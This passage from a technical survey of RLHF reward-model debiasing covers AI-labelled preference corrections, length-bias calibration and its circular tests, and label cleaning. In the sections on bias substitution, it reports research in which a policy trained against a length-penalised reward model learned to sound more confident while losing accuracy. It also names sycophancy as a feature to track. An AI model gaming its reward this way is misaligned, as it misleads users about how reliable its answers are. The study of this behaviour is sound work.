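*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first trains an auxiliary preference model, then uses it to train a simpler reward model. The reward model's loss is the loss on the human labels, minus the loss on the auxiliary model's labels for the same pairs, plus the loss on the auxiliary model's labels for newly generated pairs. If the auxiliary model has memorised the human labels, the first two terms cancel, and the reward model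 learns only to imitate the auxiliary model.

### How often training reuses the human labels

An independent labeller keeps the correction from vanishing, but the policy may still train on each human label many times. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the usual assumption in its theory that every training step draws a new batch of human-labelled pairs, independent of everything that happened before. Its experiments, like the others, draw repeatedly from a fixed set.

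| Experiment | Human-labelled pairs | Uses of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 1,250 | about 26 |
| Xia and colleagues, debiased DPO on movie reviews | 20% of the dataset | 3 |
| Xia and colleagues, debiased DPO on summaries | 20% of the dataset | 2 |
| Frankel and colleagues, artificial data | 50 | about 1,280 |
| Frankel and colleagues, reward model with 1% human labels | about 780 | about 25 |
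| Frankel and colleagues, DPO with 5% human labels | about 2,900 | about 5 |

The figures for Pham and colleagues and for Frankel and colleagues are calculated from the published batch sizes and training lengths. For the artificial data, the calculation assumes that each batch contains 32 human-labelled pairs. For the last two rows, it assumes that an epoch is one pass through the larger, AI-labelled set. If so, even one epoch uses each human label about five times.

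Xia and colleagues also debias identity preference optimisation, which directly raises the probability that people prefer the policy's answers. They trained for one epoch, and the policy generates new answers at every step, but the algorithm computes the correction from the same human-labelled set each time.

Reusing human labels that the policy has already trained on introduces Efron's optimism, the amount by which training error understates error on new data, into each training step. Once the policy assigns a 98% probability to the recorded winner, training on that label again barely changes the policy, while a fresh human label might still expose a mistake. The human-labelled batch then gives a biased estimate of how the policy should be updated next.

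The debiased loss's amplified targets can also make training diverge. If the labeller says 0 and the person says 1, the target is 4, and the loss on that pair is $-4\log p+3\log(1-p)$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Ordinary training stops pushing on a pair once the policy has learned its label, but here the push never falls below 3, even if the person's choice was noise. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately would therefore drive the two scores apart indefinitely. Pham and colleagues' theorem rules this out by assuming bounded score differences. In practice, training has to rely on small learning rates and a limited number of steps to prevent it.

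The danger should grow with the share of AI labels. Pham and colleagues also tried about 1,250 human labels with nearly 99,000 AI-labelled pairs, or about 80 AI labels for each human one. The PickScore was 21.89, almost the same as the 21.91 with the original 3,750 human labels. The extra AI labels evidently did little harm but brought no benefit.

### Accepting some bias

The argument so far treats any leftover bias as a failure. Frankel and colleagues reply that insisting on an unbiased correction can cost more than it gains, because a correction based on few human labels is very noisy. Their method controls how much of it to apply. At each step it computes three gradients, which are the directions in which to change the model's parameters. One uses the human labels ($g_h$), one uses the AI labels on the same pairs ($g_f$), and one uses the AI labels on other pairs ($\tilde g_f$). The update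 is

$$\hat g=g_f+a\,(g_h-g_f)+b\,(\tilde g_f-g_f)$$

The weight $b$ affects only the noise. The weight $a$ determines how much of the labeller's error the human labels remove. If $B$ is the size of the bias that AI labels introduce into the gradient, the mean squared error of the update is

$$(1-a)^2B^2+\frac{(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2+a^2\sigma^2+2a(1-a-b)C}{n}+\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

Here $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of human-labelled and AI-only pairs in the batch. The gradient from one pair has variance $\sigma^2$ with a human label and $\sigma_f^2$ with an AI label, and $C$ is the covariance between the two. Unbiased methods fix $a$ at 1. Their error can then never fall below $S/n$, where $S=\sigma^2-C^2/\sigma_f^2$ is the part of the human-label noise that the AI labels cannot account for. More AI labels don't help. If AI labels are plentiful, the best choice is

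$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

and the error is $a^*S/n$. Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and the batch has 16 human labels. An unbiased method has an error of at least 0.0225. If the AI labels' bias is 0.1, the best $a$ is 0.31 and the error is 0.0069, less than a third as large. If the bias is 0.5, the best $a$ is 0.92 and the error is 0.0206, which is hardly an improvement. The case for accepting bias thus depends on having a good labeller.

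Frankel and colleagues tested this on a reward model. They froze a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained only the layer that outputs the score. With human labels for 1% of the pairs and 20% of the AI labels flipped, the reward model agreed with people on 77% of held-out comparisons. The figure was 70% for PP-SSL, an earlier unbiased method that tunes only $b$, and 64% for human labels alone. In a DPO experiment with 5% human labels and 10% of the AI labels flipped, the accuracies were 72%, 69% and 64%, in the same order.

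They also used actual models as labellers, with human labels for 5% of the pairs:

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mixture | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained score layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

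ABC-Align did best every time, but accepting bias accounts for only part of its lead. In a separate comparison, Frankel and colleagues held the weights fixed throughout training. The best biased setting, with $a$ around 0.2, reached about 69%, and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning the two methods scored about 68% and 64%. Tuning thus cost ABC-Align about 1 point and PP-SSL about 3, which doubled the gap between them. (These figures are hard to reconcile with the 77% from fewer human labels and worse AI labels, so only comparisons within each experiment are safe.)

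The last row of the table is also odd, because adding labels from an untrained score layer raised accuracy from 66% to 71%, even though that layer has no information about human preferences. This resembles the gain from CLIP's chance-level labels in the image experiments. Regularisation may explain both gains, since mixing in other labels could keep a model from fitting its few human labels too closely. Neither paper tested this. If this is right, some of the benefit of these corrections has little to do with correcting the labeller.

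In the same framework, with 1,250 human-labelled and 3,750 AI-only pairs, a labeller that has memorised the human labels produces the same update as $a=0.25$ and $b=0.75$. These values are close to the best fixed setting in the reward-model comparison, so losing the correction need not ruin the policy. But nobody chose them, and they stay the same however bad the labeller is on new pairs. With the untrained labeller, the uncorrected mixture fell to 55%, well below what the human labels achieved alone.

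Choosing $a$ well requires an estimate of the labeller's bias, which again must come from the human labels. Squaring the measured gap between the human and AI gradients would count noise in the measurement as bias. Frankel and colleagues therefore split each human-labelled batch in half and multiply measurements from one half by measurements from the other. This removes the noise within a step, but not the effect of earlier steps, because the model may already have trained on the pairs in both halves.

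In one experiment they also reused labels within a step. They trained a language model on school mathematics with a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. Automatic answer checks replaced human labels. Accuracy rose from 72.1% with checks on 5% of the problems to 75.2% with checks on 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points above PP-SSL. They computed $a$ and $b$ from the same checked batch that supplied the gradient. They acknowledge that this correlates the weights with the gradient's noise, so the error formula no longer holds exactly. Taking the weights from the previous round's batch would restore it, but the weights would lag by one round.

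## Removing length bias and then testing for it on the same responses

Reward models tend to prefer long answers, partly because the people who label comparisons do too. A program can count the characters in an answer, so a length correction needs no human labels and has none to memorise. Developers often test the correction by checking whether scores still rise with length. If they check on the same answers they used to fit the correction, it is almost certain to pass. Testing on new answers is fairer, but a correction that passes can still do harm.

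### Fitting a curve of score against length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(L)$$

Here $r^*(x)$ is the score that answer $x$ deserves, $L$ is its length in characters, and $b(L)$ is a bias that depends only on length. To separate $r^*$ from $b$, the method assumes that length carries no information about quality, so answers of different lengths deserve the same score on average. Any trend in the reward model's score with length must then be bias.

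The method traces the trend with local regression. For each answer, it takes the answers closest in length, fits a straight line to their scores, and uses the line's value at that length as a point on the curve. Closer answers count for more, and one half as far away as the farthest in the group gets 67% of the full weight. The method then reduces the weight of answers far from the curve and refits it several times, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. Subtracting the curve from the scores gives the calibrated scores. The reward model needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

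Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Calibration raised the average score by 2.93 points. Five models got worse, but none by much more than a point. The paper's headline figure of 3.11 comes from a version that first subtracts a fixed penalty per character.

They also used calibrated scores to choose training pairs for two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. A statistical adjustment reduces the effect of length on the win rate. Training with calibrated rather than uncalibrated scores raised the win rate from about 41% to 51% for Llama and from 63% to 70% for Gemma, and made the answers 15% to 24% shorter.

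### Which of these gains could be circular

On RewardBench, Huang and colleagues fitted each reward model's curve to all 5,970 answers in the benchmark and then measured the results on the same answers. But the fit uses only lengths and scores. The label that says which answer is better plays no part in it, so the optimism in Efron's formula does not arise. Their results therefore differ in how far reuse could have inflated them:

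| Result | Size | Same answers used to fit the curve? | Labels used in the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and score on RewardBench | 0.293 → 0.023 | yes | no, and the test needs none |
| RewardBench score | +2.93 points | yes | no |
| Best strength of correction on RewardBench | 1.4 times the fitted curve | yes | yes, to choose the strength |
| AlpacaEval win rate after training | +7 to +10 points | no | no |

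Only the first result is strictly circular, because its test repeats the calculation behind the correction. The best strength is circular in a milder way, because Huang and colleagues found it by comparing RewardBench accuracy across strengths. The gain at 1.4 is therefore probably a little too high, but they did not use that strength for the 2.93-point result.

The labels could also have influenced the choice of neighbourhood width. The researchers set it to 90% of the answers because, they explained, the benchmark was too small for a narrow one. When they tried widths from 10% to 100%, the average gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points, so picking the width by its result could have added at most about 0.3 points.

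The lengths of the answers in RewardBench raise a more serious doubt about the gain than reuse does. Huang and colleagues note that the shorter answer is the right choice in 60% of the benchmark's pairs, and in 90% of those in its hardest chat subset. Length therefore predicts quality in this benchmark, contrary to their assumption, and a correction that moves scores towards shorter answers will gain accuracy whether or not it has isolated a bias. Adding more pairs with the same mix of lengths would not remove this advantage.

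### A length test that cannot fail

Suppose a developer fits a straight line instead of a curve. The slope of score $r$ on length $L$ is $b$, and the corrected score is $r-bL$. Its covariance with length on the same answers is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r-bL,\,L)=\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}\,\mathrm{Var}(L)=0$$

So the correlation between length and score is exactly zero after the correction. It would be zero even if the scores were random numbers, or if longer answers really were better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove the same for a regression on several features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Subtracting the length term sets the length coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Repeating the regression on the same responses can give no other result, so a developer who does this will conclude that the correction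 removed length bias and affected nothing else.

Local regression does not bring the correlation to exactly zero, but it comes close, reducing it from 0.293 to 0.023. The obvious remedy is to measure the correlation on new answers.

Testing a straight-line correction on new answers would change the result very little. The line has only one slope to estimate, and the error in that slope leaves a correlation of about $1/\sqrt n$ between length and the corrected reward on new answers from the same source, where $n$ is the number of answers used in the fit. With 5,970 independent answers, this is 0.013. A curve is more flexible and would leave somewhat more. Reusing the fitted answers makes this test worthless as evidence, but a test on new answers would probably have given nearly the same result.

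### Passing the test on new prompts

Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt, then fitted the length curve on some of the prompts and tested it on the rest. (Their paper first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision.) The test used 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correction worked on the new AlpacaEval prompts by one measure, the correlation between length and score pooled over the answers to all prompts. The absolute value of this correlation, averaged over five reward models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

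But a reward model only ever has to compare answers to the same prompt. Pooling the prompts mixes this comparison with another, between prompts that call for long answers and prompts that call for short ones. A small example shows what can go wrong:

| Prompt | Answer length | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

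The reward model gives both answers to each prompt the same score, so length does not affect how it ranks them. But when the prompts are pooled, score rises with length by 0.008 points per unit, because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this trend from the scores brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero and leaves the longer answer to each prompt 0.8 points behind the shorter one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the shorter answer now has a 69% chance of winning, up from 50%.

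Lamparth and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within each prompt and averaged it over prompts. They used each reward model, with and without the correction, to select the best of the 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, they compared the selected answers by length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model's choices, where 50% means no difference. On GSM8K, they compared the share of correct solutions.

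| Reward model | AlpacaEval, within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval, win rate | GSM8K, within-prompt correlation | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
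| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the correction changed three reward models from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher, and it strengthened a fourth model's existing bias towards shorter answers. On GSM8K, the four newer models' scores hardly depended on length at first, with an average correlation of 0.02 in absolute value. After the correction the average was 0.12, and all four models scored longer answers higher. Their fitted curves must have sloped downwards on GSM8K, perhaps because hard problems get both longer solutions and lower scores.

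The correction's effect on the chosen answers is less clear than its effect on the correlations. Two win rates are significantly below 50% and two significantly above it, but all are within 2 points of it. The model with the largest reversal, Skywork Qwen 0.6B, also has the best win rate. The only large drop in quality is the 3.6-point loss on GSM8K, about 29 problems out of 807. Lamparth and colleagues also ran the method at its standard settings, without adjusting it for each model. The experiment shows that a near-zero pooled correlation is a poor guide to the preferences that matter, but it is weaker evidence that the correction usually makes choices worse.

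It doesn't overturn the original training results either. Huang and colleagues chose training pairs from answers to the same prompt, so their win rates already reflect within-prompt preferences. They also found that reward models with a stronger length preference gained more from calibration, and most of the newer models in the re-evaluation had only a weak one. (DeBERTa, which had the strongest, gained almost nothing, so this cannot be the whole explanation.)

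Anyone with several scored answers per prompt could have detected this failure by computing the correlation between length and score within each prompt, without training a new policy or collecting new answers. Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the correction prevents the failure, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend centring the correction this way.

They compared the curve with a method that removes the direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long from short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the method moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models and raised the win rate above 50% for four, but the fifth fell to 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth both worked on that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

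### Penalising length during training

Best-of-N only selects from answers the policy would have written without it. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, so it can learn other ways to raise its score when longer answers no longer score higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they looked for it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's score (a token is a word or part of a word) and ran the training four times at each setting.

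| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length (tokens) | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

On TriviaQA, the policy answers factual questions in its own words and states how likely each answer is to be right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change the MMLU result, but the strongest penalty lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well, as the chance that a correct answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without a penalty had none of these effects.

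Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to write long answers turned into pressure to sound confident. They reason that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging, which makes answers longer. The harm is well documented in this experiment, but the explanation is less certain. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence when it scored the trained policy's answers. The four runs at the strongest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

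The researchers set the penalty in advance instead of estimating it, so they reused no data, and holding out data could not have prevented the damage.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark that only scores a fixed collection of answers is guaranteed to predict such damage, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof reduces each answer to three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three numbers are independent in the test set. The proof then covers four possible starting policies for training, which differ only in how length is related to the other two numbers in the answers they produce.

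Training against a reward shifts the average of each number by its covariance with the reward, divided by a constant $\beta$ that controls how closely the policy must stay to its starting point. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of any feature $\phi$ by

$$\Delta_\phi=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, L)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers. If each number has variance 1 and $\beta$ is 1, the four cases are:

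| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any benchmark score would be the same as well. But the correction helps in two rows and does harm in the other two. In the last row, for example, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, so removing the reward for length also removes an incentive for quality.

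The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, which most people would welcome. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an irrelevant feature as redirected pressure, so their category of substitution is broader than its name suggests. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because if the length–confidence correlation were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by 0.5, as in their training experiment, and the benchmark scores would still be identical.

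According to a second theorem, a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing answers from two policies, one trained with the correction and one without, on true quality and every irrelevant feature of interest. This is true almost by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these comparisons. In practice, nobody can measure true quality directly or list every feature a policy might exploit. They suggest running best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run from at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. They acknowledge that passing this test would rule out substitution only among the features measured.

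The theorem also makes it possible to avoid training the policies. If the test answers come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ simulates the effect of training. The same answers can represent both trained policies if they are weighted once with the original scores as $r$ and once with the corrected scores. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces, because it then depends on only a few answers.

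The proof shows that identical scores can go with opposite outcomes, but not how often they do, so fixed benchmarks can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the resulting policies' performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on this fixed benchmark was a fairly good guide, though reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

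For a team deciding what data to collect, the difference between reused and shifted data matters more than any of these figures. New answers from the same source fix double dipping, as does cross-fitting the length curve, but neither fixes the shift that occurs when training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the test. Dividing the original answers into more folds leaves every fold with the same mix of answers, and all four starting policies in the proof would pass. To tell them apart, the team needs answers from the policies that the two rewards produce, or a sound estimate of what those answers would be.

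### What 30 published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues searched 30 papers on correcting reward-model biases for this kind of evidence. Five methods lowered quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 improved the policy's answers on some measure of quality, but their developers did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 papers did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers.

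In one of the clearer failures, Bu and colleagues balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on the resulting reward model won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the method had apparently overcorrected for length.

No paper met the standard, but this is less damning than it sounds, because Lamparth and colleagues set the standard themselves and most of the papers came out before it. A method that lacks the evidence may still work. Still, the gap is hard to dismiss when the papers didn't measure confidence, the measurement that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

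### Fitting and removing the bias in turns

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the length curve during training instead of subtracting it afterwards. The method starts with a reward model trained in the usual way. A small second network then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone, and training alternates between the two. For eight steps, the small network learns to maximize the correlation between its predictions and the reward model's scores. For the next eight, the reward model learns to predict the human labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions.

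Both networks train on the same pool of about 30,000 comparisons, which could cause own-observation bias, though alternating between the networks may limit it. If training makes only one pass through the data, as the reported single epoch suggests, each batch trains either the small network or the reward model, but not both. The curve would then be fitted to different comparisons from the ones it corrects, much as in sample splitting.

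The reward model's penalty also depends on a correlation within a small batch, which is a separate problem. A batch of 16 comparisons has 32 answers, and the correlation between two unrelated quantities over 32 items has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The reward model therefore learns to cancel some correlations that are due to chance. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much this matters.

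They tested the result on 5,000 other comparisons, so the test does not reuse the same data. They split these comparisons by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The longer answer won 58% of the time, so always choosing it would score 100% in the first group, 0% in the second and 58% overall. The corrected reward model did worse than the original where the longer answer had won and better where the shorter one had, with slightly lower accuracy overall. This split is more informative than a correlation because it can reveal a correction that goes too far in either direction.

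Zhao and colleagues also used the reward model for best-of-N and training policies. Lamparth and colleagues report that length-controlled win rates rose and answers were shorter in all seven settings, but that nobody measured what happened to other features.

### Calibrating to a leaderboard

In *CHARM* (2025), Zhu, Tan and colleagues correct a preference for particular language models. Several reward models score answers from one version of Gemma 2 9B higher than answers from much stronger models. As a standard, Zhu and colleagues use Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes give each model an Elo score, as in chess, which predicts how often it should win:

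$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_R-E_O)/400}}$$

Here $E_O$ is the score of the overrated model and $E_R$ is that of a reference model. A model 100 points behind should win 36% of the time. If the reward model gives it an average chance of 80%, Zhu and colleagues subtract a constant from the reward for each of its answers to lower that average to 36%. They then relabel about 20,000 pairs of answers with the adjusted rewards and train the reward model further on them.

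The bias measure is the gap between the reward model's win rate and the Elo win rate, divided by the larger of $P$ and $1-P$. In the example this is 0.44/0.64, or 0.69. The adjustment brings it to zero on the same answers because a single constant can always make one average match one target. The retrained reward model may not match the target exactly, but testing its agreement with Elo scores still uses the standard that determined its training labels. Testing on new prompts avoids reusing the same answers but not the same standard. Better agreement would be stronger evidence if it were found on language models that played no part in the adjustment.

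Two other benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench, do not use Elo scores. On RM-Bench, the five reward models retrained on adjusted labels scored an average of 0.74 points higher than the originals. They scored 0.64 points higher than versions that Zhu and colleagues retrained on the same pairs with unadjusted labels, so most of the improvement came from the adjustment rather than the extra training.

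The results are less reassuring when that average is broken down by difficulty. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better answer also has the more attractive length or formatting, and hard pairs, in which the worse one does. Compared with retraining on unadjusted labels, the correction raised accuracy on easy pairs for all five reward models and lowered it on hard pairs for four. For Mistral-RM, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.5% on easy pairs and fell from 40.0% to 36.3% on hard pairs. This pattern would be expected if the correction had reduced a preference for one language model while increasing a preference for style. Arena voters may be the source of the style preference, because they favour longer answers, and controlling for length changes the rankings considerably. The differences are mostly a few points or less and come without error bars, so an increased preference for style is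 only a possibility.

### Counterfactual training pairs

Another approach adds training comparisons in which only one feature changes much, such as a concise answer paired with a padded version of the same content. These pairs train the reward model not to give higher scores for length alone. But if a developer generates the test pairs with the same language model and instructions as the training pairs, the reward model could pass the test by recognising that particular kind of padding, even though no pair appears in both sets.

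In *Mitigating length bias in RLHF through a causal lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used such pairs to train a reward model and then a policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that this policy gave shorter answers than one trained on the uncorrected reward model and had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (37.2% compared with 19.0%). Such a large gain on newly written answers is good evidence that the correction helped, though it comes from one small language model and has no error bars.

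The test of the reward model itself is much weaker. It counted only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. Also scoring the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, as Zhao and colleagues did, would have exposed such a model.

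## Cleaning preference labels with a reward model trained on them

A length correction changes only a reward model's scores, but developers also correct the labels. They train a reward model on the labels, find the comparisons in which it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, and treat those labels as suspect. They then flip the suspect labels, soften them from 1 to something like 0.8, or drop the comparisons, and train a new reward model on the result.

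Preference labels are noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites figures showing that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73%. But a reward model used to check the labels it was trained on may have learned to agree with the wrong ones.

### Ten reward models and one training set

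Wang and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They held out 10% for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest, shuffling the order each time. They defined the preference strength of a comparison as the average lead of the chosen answer:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(\text{chosen}_i)-r_m(\text{rejected}_i)\big]$$

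Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons. To test how useful these comparisons were, Wang and colleagues sorted the training set by strength into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models from the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and those from the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

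All ten models had trained on the comparisons they scored. Shuffling made the models differ, but they all learned from the same labels, so averaging their scores does not remove a label's influence on its own score. That influence was probably modest here, because the models made only one pass through the data, and training and validation accuracy rose almost together. Models that had memorised their labels would have produced hardly any negative strengths.

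The best evidence that low strength indicates a wrong label comes from the validation set. Wang and colleagues sorted it by strength into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label the comparisons again. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the strongest group, 54.4% where strength was near zero, and 16.4% in the weakest group. No model had trained on these comparisons, so the figures describe held-out scoring, but Wang and colleagues used in-sample scoring to choose which training labels to change. The weakest group is about 3% of the validation set, whereas they flipped 10% to 20% of the training labels.

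### A thousand comparisons with a hundred wrong labels

In-sample scoring can go wrong in two ways. To tell them apart, suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a team flags every label the reward model contradicts.

First, assume the wrong labels are random. On comparisons it has not trained on, the model picks the truly better answer 80% of the time, regardless of the label. With out-of-fold scoring, it contradicts 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the 900 right ones. With in-sample scoring, suppose it has memorised 90% of the labels and behaves as before on the rest. It then contradicts only 8 wrong labels and 18 right ones.

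Now suppose the errors follow a pattern. The longer answer is better in 700 comparisons and the shorter one in 300, but people wrongly chose the longer answer in 100 of those 300. The reward model has learned to prefer whichever answer is longer. Its out-of-fold predictions contradict the 200 labels that favour the shorter answer, all of which are correct, and none of the 100 wrong labels.

| Model's errors | Scoring | Labels flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong | Wrong labels after flipping | Wrong labels after dropping |
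|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | out-of-fold | 260 | 80 | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| Random | in-sample | 26 | 8 | 110 of 1,000 | 92 of 974 (9.4%) |
| Length bias | out-of-fold | 200 | 0 | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| Length bias | in-sample | 20 | 0 | 120 of 1,000 | 100 of 980 (10.2%) |

A reward model that has memorised its training labels agrees with most of the wrong ones, so a team that sees only 26 contradictions may conclude that its data are clean. Scoring each label with a model that wasn't trained on it (out-of-fold scoring) fixes this, but it doesn't fix a bias shared across the dataset, because a model trained on any of the folds learns the same bias. When the labels share a bias, out-of-fold scoring does more damage than in-sample scoring, because it contradicts correct labels that a model would have agreed with had it memorised them.

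Flipping the flagged labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Dropping them reduces the error rate if they are wrong more often than labels in general, which is much easier to achieve. Developers usually change only the labels the model contradicts most strongly, because a larger share of those should be wrong.

Noisy labels may themselves encourage a length bias. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with some labels deliberately swapped. The correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, when the labels carried no information at all. (The two figures may be different kinds of correlation, as the paper uses a different symbol for each.)

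The biased case also weakens the finding that reward models trained on the lowest groups did worse than guessing. A model trained only on the 200 flagged comparisons would learn to prefer shorter answers. On new comparisons labelled by the same people, who choose the longer answer 80% of the time, it would match their labels 20% of the time. Flipping the 200 labels before training would raise this to 80%, even though all 200 were correct to begin with.

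### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses held-out scoring to clean labels in ordinary classification, such as naming the object in a photograph. The method needs each item's label and the probability of each class, predicted by a model that wasn't trained on that item. These probabilities came from four-fold cross-validation. Each class's threshold is the average probability the model gives that class among items labelled with it. An item labelled A counts as a probable B if its probability of B reaches B's threshold. The method removes such items and trains a new model on the rest.

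For comparisons, the two classes would be "first answer better" and "second answer better". If the model gives recorded winners an average out-of-fold probability of 70%, a label is suspect when the model gives the recorded loser at least 70%. If the model has memorised the labels and scores them in-sample, the threshold rises to perhaps 98% while recorded losers get 2%, so the method finds no errors. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) also notes that the probabilities would be over-confident without cross-validation.

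Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the item's true class. If the two answers appear in random order, this means assuming that every comparison is equally likely to have a wrong label. But people make more mistakes when the answers are close in quality, and a preference for longer answers also breaks the assumption.

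Out-of-fold scoring can still miss most errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a test on document images, using models that had not trained on the test pages. A review found that 11.8% of the test labels were wrong. Confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every label the model contradicted found 24% to 38% of the wrong labels, but only 38% to 53% of the flagged labels were wrong. The models may have learned the same kinds of mistakes from their training labels.

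### Changing labels during training

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use in-sample predictions on purpose. After each pass through the data, they move every label $y$ towards the model's current prediction $p$:

$$y\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,p$$

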